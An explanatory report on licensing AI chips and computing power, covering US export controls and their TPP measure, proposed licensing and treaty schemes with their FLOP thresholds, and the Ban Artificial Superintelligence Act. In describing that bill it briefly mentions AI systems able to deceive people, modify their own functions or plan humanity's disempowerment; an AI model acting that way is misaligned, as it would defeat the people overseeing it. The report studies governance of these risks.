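# Government licensing of AI chips and computing power, and whether hardware can be controlled

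## What does it mean to license computing power, and why choose chips?

Licensing computing power means requiring someone to get official permission before doing a specified thing with the chips that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on, such as shipping them abroad, buying them, renting them out, or using a great many of them on one job. Only export licensing has much of a legal record. The United States brought the most powerful AI chips under it in October 2022. Specialists shorten "computing power" to "compute" and call the wider field compute governance, which also includes subsidies, public data centres and reporting duties. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) was the first full statement of the case for compute governance. Its nineteen authors, from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI, did not all endorse every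 idea in the paper, and they argued for chips as a point of control without settling on any one scheme.

### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor built or sold for AI work in data centres. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on screens. Drawing an image means doing the same simple calculation for millions of points at once, and training a neural network involves much the same kind of work. The network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. During training, the chips pass a batch of data through the network, multiplying it by the weights, and compare the output with the right answer (for a language model, the word that came next). They then adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error and repeat this with the next batch. Nearly all of this work is multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third.

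A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, so a multiply-and-add counts as two. FLOP measures the size of a computing job, and FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a machine. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a rated speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and his successor revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. A single H100 running at its rated speed would take about 3,200 years to perform that many operations, and 20,000 of them would take about two months. Real runs take longer because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

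Developers also need many chips because each has limited memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would fill twenty-five of them before training began. Each chip computes part of every adjustment to the weights, and the chips must pool their results before the next step, so the H100 has a special link to its neighbours that carries 900 gigabytes per second. This exchange takes longer when the chips are farther apart. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in the magazine Asterisk, explains that longer delays between chips lengthen training and can make the model worse. Developers therefore pack the chips into racks in one place and join them with very fast cables, an arrangement called a cluster.

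Training ends with a fixed set of weights. Running the model, or inference, means passing new inputs through those weights to get answers. One copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, against the thousands that trained it. But a popular service runs many copies, and Sastry and colleagues judged that most AI compute already went to inference. They cite estimates, now several years old, that inference made up 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud business and 60% of Google's machine-learning energy use. A frontier training run is a single large job, which makes it easier for a licensing authority to spot than inference, which anyone with a copy of the weights, even a stolen one, can do on small machines anywhere. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on the use of finished models would miss too much by themselves, and that governments also need some control over development.

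### How officials and researchers measure chips

US export rules use their own measure of a chip's computing power, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, sets out the formula in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add computations per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each computation as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed given on a data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

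Nvidia's specifications for the main version of the H100 list 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut for networks in which many weights are zero, and Nvidia says the shortcut doubles standard performance. The export rule counts only dense calculations, which don't use the shortcut, so the right input is half the advertised number, about 989. Multiplying that by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip does twice as many operations on them. For 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations use more than AI does, the result is only about 4,300. That is below the 2023 rule's main threshold of 4,800, which is equal to 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but the rule uses a chip's highest score, so the H100 exceeds it. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the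 chip in square millimetres.

TPP describes one chip, so researchers prefer to compare stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU, a custom AI chip, does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because it relies on paper specifications. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million in January 2026. According to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data,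 the stock has been growing at that rate, which would bring it above 40 million by December 2026.

### Why chips and not data or algorithms

One reason to choose chips is that compute has driven much of AI's progress. Sastry and colleagues report that between 2010 and 2023 the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, while GPU performance per dollar doubled only every two years or more. Developers made up the difference by spending more money on more chips in larger clusters. They had good reason to, because research on "scaling laws" had found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together. Compute is therefore a fair proxy for what a general-purpose model can do, but a poor one for narrow systems, some of which do impressive things with little compute. Sastry and colleagues concede that a dangerous narrow model could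 fall below any threshold set in FLOP.

AI depends on data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it can be detected, measured and withheld, and because few companies make the chips.

Large clusters are hard to hide. By the paper's figures, 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before storage, networking and cooling. The buildings that house them need permits and grid connections, and often show up on satellite images. The global stock of AI chips in January 2026 required over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A determined government could still put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. An inspector can also learn little from a satellite image about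 the work inside, which in most large data centres is ordinary computing.

Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by switching it off. While one user occupies the chip, nobody else can use the same capacity. Data and algorithms are different because anyone can copy them almost for free once they are published. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. The case for controlling chips is weaker once a model has been trained, because the model is a file that people can copy. Denying a company chips can stop it from training a frontier model, but does much less to stop it from running a model that somebody else has released, which takes far fewer chips.

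The simplest of the claims is that computing power can be quantified. Officials can count chips and read their speed, memory and bandwidth off a data sheet. Talent has no comparable measure, since the usual ones, such as citation counts, vary by field and favour older researchers.

The supply chain is currently the strongest reason to choose chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC of Taiwan, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, held a record 72.5% of its market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers chips of every grade. For advanced chips alone, Sastry and colleagues put TSMC's share at about 90% in 2020.

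High-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor in an AI chip, comes from three main suppliers. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK hynix 50% of revenue in the same quarter, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total is 101% because of rounding). SK hynix had 58% three months earlier, so shares can shift quickly even while the suppliers stay the same.

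*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* reports that Nvidia designs the chips that provide more than 60% of AI computing power, and that Google and Amazon design the chips that provide most of the rest. Older accounts often put Nvidia's share at over 90%, but that figure covers only data-centre GPUs and leaves out the custom chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

Some steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers. By comparison, each dual-use product on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that took part in the 2024 paper. The institute adds that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, so a rule confined to them would not affect phones or games consoles.

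However, this concentration may not last. Export controls give China a reason to build its own supply chain. Huawei already designs AI chips in enough volume for Epoch AI to track them, and Chinese industry had produced a 7-nanometre chip for Huawei's phones by the time Sastry and colleagues wrote. The same paper cites analysts who think manufacturers could make high-end chips without EUV machines, though considerably less efficiently. For now, only the United States, home of the leading designers, and the few partners that host the other bottlenecks have this leverage.

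### Five acts that a government could license

"Licensing compute" can mean requiring a licence for any of five acts. Each licence would apply to a different party and need a different measure.

| Act | Who would need the licence | Natural measure |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting chips | The seller or shipper | TPP of each chip |
| Owning chips | The buyer | Number of chips, or H100-equivalents |
| Renting chips out | The cloud company | Compute supplied to each customer |
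| Operating a large cluster | The data-centre operator | FLOP/s of the whole cluster |
| Starting a large training run | The AI developer | Total FLOP of the run |

One company may do several of these things, but often different companies do them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* treats who owns compute and who uses it as separate questions. The distinction matters because most AI developers rent their compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental market outside China, so a licence to own chips would apply mainly to them and would affect developers who rent only through the companies they rent from. An export licence applies when a chip crosses a border, so it does not cover chips that stay in the country and, by itself, does not stop foreign customers from renting those chips over the internet.

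A licence for clusters comes closer to the activity that worries governments. Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold at clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers. Few organisations have a cluster that large, but one that can train a frontier model may be used only to answer search queries. Licensing the training run itself would target the creation of new models most directly, but it would be the hardest option to police. A run leaves no physical trace apart from the cluster, so the authority would depend on records kept by the developer or its cloud provider.

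### Licences and lighter duties

A licensing requirement makes an act unlawful until an official approves it. For example, a company must apply for a licence before it sells Nvidia's H200 to a buyer in China. Officials used to start from a presumption of refusal, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) rule of 15 January, they may judge applications for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 case by case if certain conditions are met.

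Registration records information but doesn't grant permission. The chip registry that Asterisk describes would list each chip's unique number and its owner, and the entry would change whenever the chip was sold. A reporting rule requires someone to tell the government about an act without having to wait for approval, as Executive Order 14110 did for training runs above 10^26 operations. Know-your-customer rules require cloud companies to find out who is renting their chips, much as banks check who is opening an account.

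In practice, these duties come close to licensing. Asterisk also proposes that developers "preregister" large training runs by declaring what they intend to train and which safety tests they will apply. Penalties for non-compliance would range from fines to confiscation of chips and termination of the run. This is formally registration, but if the government can halt a run for failing a safety standard, the developer is close to needing a licence.

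## What licensing schemes have been proposed, and where do they draw the line?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and should be able to revoke the licence. He said compute would be the easiest way to draw the line, though he wasn't sure it was the best. In September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework with no numerical threshold. It proposed that an independent body license developers of advanced general-purpose models and of models for high-risk uses.

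Congress enacted neither idea. The Biden administration imposed only reporting requirements, which the Trump administration revoked. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that a European-style system of prior approval would be disastrous. By September 2026 industry opinion had shifted again. President Trump's resistance to calls for more government oversight put him at odds with Altman and other AI executives, Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

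Researchers and campaigners outside Congress worked out licensing in much more detail than the senators did. The senators' 2023 proposals would have let a licensed company keep building larger models. Four schemes published in 2025 would set a point beyond which the licensing authority stops granting approval, to keep companies from building AI that people could not control.

### Licences below a ceiling

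*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, both propose that governments license large training runs and ban the largest. Miotti and colleagues want to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people) for twenty years. Aguirre would also rule out artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) and have developers build more limited tools instead.

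*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) breaks these and six other proposals down into individual measures. According to the paper, a developer under either scheme would need an authority's approval before starting a training run above 10^25 FLOP and could not lawfully train above 10^27 FLOP. Both schemes also limit computing speed. *A Narrow Path* starts licensing at 10^17 FLOP/s and bans at 10^19 FLOP/s, while *Keep the Future Human* sets these thresholds at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP/s.

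*A Narrow Path* adds an "application licence" for changes that make an existing model more capable. The requirement has no FLOP threshold, so a change that uses little compute could need a licence if it added enough capability. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers, and inspectors could visit sites. Aguirre leans more on technical checks, such as cryptographic proof of what a training run did and limits on how fast chips exchange data. Both schemes include kill switches, so an authority that refused or withdrew a licence could shut the hardware down without the operator's cooperation.

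### Licences that run out

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments halt large training runs before a dangerous model exists. Most of the group are independent researchers, and one is from the campaign group PauseAI. They argue that controls applied only when a company releases a model would come too late. They would license the manufacture, export and use of chips.

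Production licences would limit how many powerful chips are made. Chip-producing countries would agree on quotas, and each manufacturer would apply to its national regulator for permission to produce above a set amount. The model is the US Drug Enforcement Administration's system of yearly production quotas for controlled drugs, which are based on expected legitimate demand. A manufacturer that exceeded its quota or falsified its figures could be fined, lose its licence, or be cut off from lithography machines and design software.

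Export licences would work much as they do now, except that an international council would list the controlled chips and sort buyers into classes. National export agencies would still make the decisions, based on the chip's specifications, the buyer's identity, the intended use and the number of chips requested. They could also cap how many chips any one buyer receives.

A licence for use would give each chip a budget of computing operations (FLOP). Once that ran out, the chip's operator would have to ask a national regulator or treaty body for more. Renewal could normally be automatic, but the authority could refuse if the chip had moved to a prohibited country, if its operator had links to a banned organisation, or if the risks from AI had grown. The chip would then shut down or become extremely slow. By refusing renewals everywhere, governments could pause large-scale training, even on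 chips they had allowed companies to buy years earlier. Al Ramiah and colleagues call this "offline licensing", because an operator could deliver the new licence by hand to a chip with no internet connection. They think manufacturers could add it to existing chips within a year through a firmware update, but they rate that version's resistance to tampering as low.

Al Ramiah and colleagues explain at length how to choose a threshold but do not commit to one. They mention two figures from regulatory proposals, 10^20 FLOP/s and 10^25 FLOP, that would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten list the 10^25 figure as a strict ban, which is stronger than Al Ramiah and colleagues' discussion of thresholds supports. An expert panel would revise the limit regularly and would have reason to lower it whenever a new model matched the best existing test scores with less compute.

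### Gathering the chips into monitored sites

The strictest scheme comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty with commentary on each article. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would delay superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely.

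Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to locate every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a facility declared to an international technical body. The country would also give that body a register of the chips and update it at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned, but they would be inspected. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Later transfers of AI chips would need the technical body's approval and 14 days' notice from the country concerned. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified that they had been destroyed.

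The definition of a cluster is broad to keep owners from evading it by splitting one up. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. There is also a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. One Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack would exceed that limit, as would three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building.

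Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. The developer's government would report the run to the technical body in advance and provide all the code, supervised access to the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and either could refuse or demand changes. A laboratory in Texas would need a Chinese official's written approval even for a run that 16 H100s could finish in under three weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten call runs in this range monitored, although the requirement works like a licence.

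If the inspectors refused, the developer could not lawfully begin. A developer that went ahead anyway would be presumed under the treaty to be trying to build superintelligence. Other countries could respond with sanctions and, if those failed, with action to disrupt the project.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with exceptions that the technical body might grant for uses such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Models that existed when the treaty began would face a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. Companies have released the weights of many of these models, so governments cannot stop people from running them, but Scher and colleagues think governments could still stop people from substantially improving them.

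Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for their seemingly extreme demand that chips be gathered together. Inspectors cannot tell what a chip is doing unless they know where it is, and the security features on today's chips are too weak for remote checks. Better features might make gathering the chips unnecessary, but in late 2025 Scher and colleagues thought these were still two to five years away. The only other workable option they saw was to destroy the existing chips.

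### How far apart the lines are

| Scheme | Training that needs approval | Training banned | Computing speed that needs approval or monitoring | Computing speed banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) |
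| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Left to a panel | Left to a panel | Left to a panel | Left to a panel |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of older models) | More than 16 H100-equivalents | None |

The figures for *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The conversions into chips use the H100's 16-bit speed, rounded to 10^15 FLOP/s.

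The training limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Every run large enough to need a licence under *A Narrow Path* or *Keep the Future Human* would be illegal under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues. The treaty would also have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, while the other two proposals would not have required a training licence for it.

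The thresholds are easier to understand as the time a cluster would take to reach each one, assuming its chips achieve 40% of their rated speed.

| Cluster | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 H100s | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
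| 10,000 H100s | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

As the table shows, limiting a cluster's speed gives inspectors time to notice when an operator breaks the limit on training. With the largest cluster that *A Narrow Path* allows, an operator would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, which is plenty of time. With the largest that *Keep the Future Human* allows, 10^20 FLOP/s, the same run would take less than ten months. President Biden's executive order had only required a report for clusters at that level.

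Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s for similar reasons. They calculate that an undeclared cluster of that size would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. These times are shorter than those in the table because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and 50% utilisation. Two years is long enough to make a secret run unattractive. The limit on further training of older models is less secure, because on the same assumptions an owner of 16 H100s could break it by reaching 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, without having to declare the chips.

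### Why critics reject these lines

Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues treat this as a reason to set the limit low, since a limit that is too high could be disastrous. They object to a ceiling like 10^27 FLOP because developers might train a dangerous model well before reaching it. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over four years, and training it would require only a license instead of being banned. The treaty would therefore restrict research on AI algorithms as well as training, a step Scher and colleagues call controversial and normally a bad idea.

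The treaty's low limit would also ban work that was already fairly common by mid-2025, when developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept that the ban would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, and would hurt industry and financial markets. They compare it to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of their largest warships.

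Inspectors would also struggle to find small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that governments could detect most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, provided nobody was trying to hide them, because such sites need unusual cooling equipment that shows up on satellite images. A site with 1,000 uses the same kind of cooling as a hotel or hospital, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But the treaty's limit of 16 chips is about 600 times smaller, and clusters at the licensing thresholds of 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s are also too small for satellites to detect reliably. Scher and colleagues admit that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be "quite difficult". They expect governments to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting and whistleblowers.

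Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, criticises the thresholds already in law for staying fixed as the industry changes. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, the same threshold at which Miotti and Aguirre would require a licence, but a developer who crosses it must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents, not seek permission first. Because developers use more compute every year, a fixed line catches more and more models. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, therefore recommend raising the European line to 10^26. Scher and colleagues would lower the line instead, because models below any given line become more capable each year. They disagree about whether the line should cover only the few most advanced models or every model above a fixed level of danger.

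Ansari also objects that governments rely on developers to report their own compute use. No authority in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom has an independent technical way to check these reports. This matters more for licensing than for reporting, because a developer who expects to be refused a licence has a strong motive to understate the size of a run or split it into parts. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could get round limits on individual chips by splitting a run. Their answer depends partly on secure counters inside the chips, which Ansari considers not yet mature enough for the job.

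Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and no choice of threshold in the treaty would solve that problem. In September 2026, President Trump repeated at the United Nations his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

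Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled this bill the day after Trump's speech. Its line depends on what an AI system can do, regardless of how much compute went into it. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The words "match or" make the definition wider than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because the ban would cover a system that was only as good as people at many things.

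The summary gives no limit in chips, FLOP or FLOP/s and describes no licence to own or operate a cluster. Its only relevant item is export controls, which it lists among the policies the United States should use to prevent superintelligence abroad. It does not specify which goods the controls would cover.

The bill does require permission to release AI models. Advanced AI development would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, according to Roll Call, companies would submit their plans to the department before development and need its final approval before releasing a model to the public. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people or to modify their own functions. People who tried to evade the bans or the pause could face up to 20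 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred a line based on capability, which would also cover dangerous models that took little compute to train. They settled for FLOP because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The department would face the same difficulty when reviewing a company's plans, since it could test for deception or weapons knowledge only once the model existed. It would also need a way to learn of companies that never submitted a plan. According to the summary, the department would monitor advanced systems at every stage, but the summary mentions no check on chips or data centres that would reveal a secret system.

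Sanders had targeted hardware directly in another bill six months earlier. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt all construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI, and builders could not apply for a licence to proceed. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections.

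The superintelligence bill has supporters inside the industry, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself. Other people who worry about superintelligence have not backed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Casar said that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Cappelletti said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

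## Which chips and uses already need a licence?

Export control is the only licensing system for AI chips now in operation. In October 2022, BIS began requiring licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and it has since extended the requirement to dozens of other countries. An American company that buys 100,000 of the same chips for a data centre in Texas needs no licence. The rules have changed nearly every year. The latest version took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers chips in foreign data centres that rent out a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

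### How an export licence works

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, and many of them never enter the United States. American export law still covers them under the "foreign direct product rule", which applies to chips made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a factory that depends on American equipment. The law also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. A Malaysian company that sells a rack of AI servers to another Malaysian company may therefore need an American licence.

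The seller starts by classifying the product. On the US control list, entry 3A090 covers advanced chips and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. A data-centre chip falls into the strictest part of 3A090 if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine to match a large one. Nvidia's H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same processing speed, so its TPP is also about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

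The seller then checks where the chip is going and who controls the buyer. The following rules have applied to chips like the H200 since 19 November.

| Buyer | Is a US licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A company in the United States | No |
| Anyone in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran | Yes |
| A company elsewhere abroad with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places | Yes |
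| A buyer in certain other restricted countries, such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates | Yes |
| A buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless its headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the seller files reports |
| A buyer in most other countries, such as Germany or Japan | No, unless the seller knows that the data centre will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China, Macau or an embargoed country |

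Some sales need a licence because of who the buyer is, even if the table shows no requirement. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence for goods other buyers can get without one, and separate rules apply to military users and weapons programmes.

If the sale needs a licence, the seller applies through BIS's website and states the product, the quantity, the companies that will handle it, the final user and the purpose. BIS sends the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which normally have 30 days to give their views. If the departments disagree, the case goes to committees of increasingly senior officials and can reach the president. The process is supposed to take no more than 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for information from the applicant.

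How officials review a licence application depends on the chip and the country. For some combinations they start with a "presumption of denial", which means they expect to refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. For others they weigh the risks of each sale case by case, and can approve it, refuse it or attach conditions.

The conditions can go well beyond how the chips are handled. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed a Saudi company and an Emirati one to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a critical account from Fudan University in Shanghai, links such approvals to wider bargains. In the same period the Emirates accepted American security terms, including removing Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in US energy and AI projects over ten years.

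### From China to the whole world

The controls of October 2022 applied to chips that combined high computing speed with the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which computed about as fast as its restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly. It sold both to China lawfully, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

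BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of link speed and relying on TPP and performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries and to foreign branches of companies based in embargoed countries. BIS said both sets of controls aimed to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture chips critical to military advantage. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of 2,368, just under another of the rule's thresholds, 2,400. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter, without publishing a new rule, that it would need a licence for the H20 too.

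Under these controls, buyers in most countries did not need a licence. Five days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, replaced them with a licence requirement covering every country. It also controlled the unpublished weights of the most advanced AI models. The rule is the closest any government has come to a worldwide licensing system for chips.

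The rule sorted countries into three groups. Companies based in the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive chips in those countries without applying for a licence each time. China and the other embargoed countries stayed under the existing restrictions. The remaining countries, which made up most of the world, faced national limits of about 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer (about 1,700 H100s) needed no licence.

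Even allied buyers had to sign a certificate, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the rule's text. The final owner of the chips signed it once, promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the allied group without permission, and not to rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. Once a buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to send the certificate to BIS.

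Cloud companies that wanted to build data centres across many countries could apply for approved status instead of seeking a licence for each shipment. In return, they had to meet security standards on ownership, supply chains, staff and data, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a company with "universal" status could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied countries. It also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another. The Biden administration was trying to use these limits to influence where the world's largest clusters would be, as well as to keep chips away from China.

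Companies had 120 days to comply, until 15 May 2025. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Industry and US allies had protested against it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the international law firm Morrison Foerster. The administration promised a replacement but did not say what it would contain. The old text stayed in the federal regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters were unsure about the parts that had only codified earlier guidance.

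### Licences for China and a second worldwide scheme

In January 2026 the administration allowed case-by-case review for some of the chips that China most wanted. To qualify under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips are far over the limit.

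The rule in the Federal Register sets several conditions for applicants. The sale must not delay deliveries to American customers or divert factory capacity from chips meant for them. Total shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States. The chips cannot go to military users, and the Chinese buyer must check its customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. A third party must test the chips before they leave the United States.

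According to Fudan University, the argument for selling is that a complete cut-off would push China to develop substitutes faster, while limited sales of older chips would bring in revenue and could keep Chinese companies a step behind. Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, replied that BIS would struggle to verify where the chips went and how buyers used them. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security warned that exporting every eligible chip could narrow the American lead.

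So far the policy has put fewer chips in China than either side expected. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The company still made $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

In early March 2026 Bloomberg reported that BIS was drafting another worldwide scheme, which would have sorted sales by the size of the purchase instead of by groups of countries. Orders of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips (roughly 2,500 H100-equivalents) would have qualified for lighter treatment. For larger orders, the buyer would probably have needed the government's approval before the seller could apply for an export licence. Fudan University expected that buyers would have to disclose what the data centre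 was for and who would rent it, and that American officials might inspect the site.

A single company buying more than 200,000 GB300s, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents, would have had to invest in American AI, and its government would have had to give security assurances. Saif Khan, a former Biden official at the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, thought the draft could help keep chips from the wrong users. But he said the requirements were too broad, and that their global reach raised concerns that the administration meant to use them as leverage over allies.

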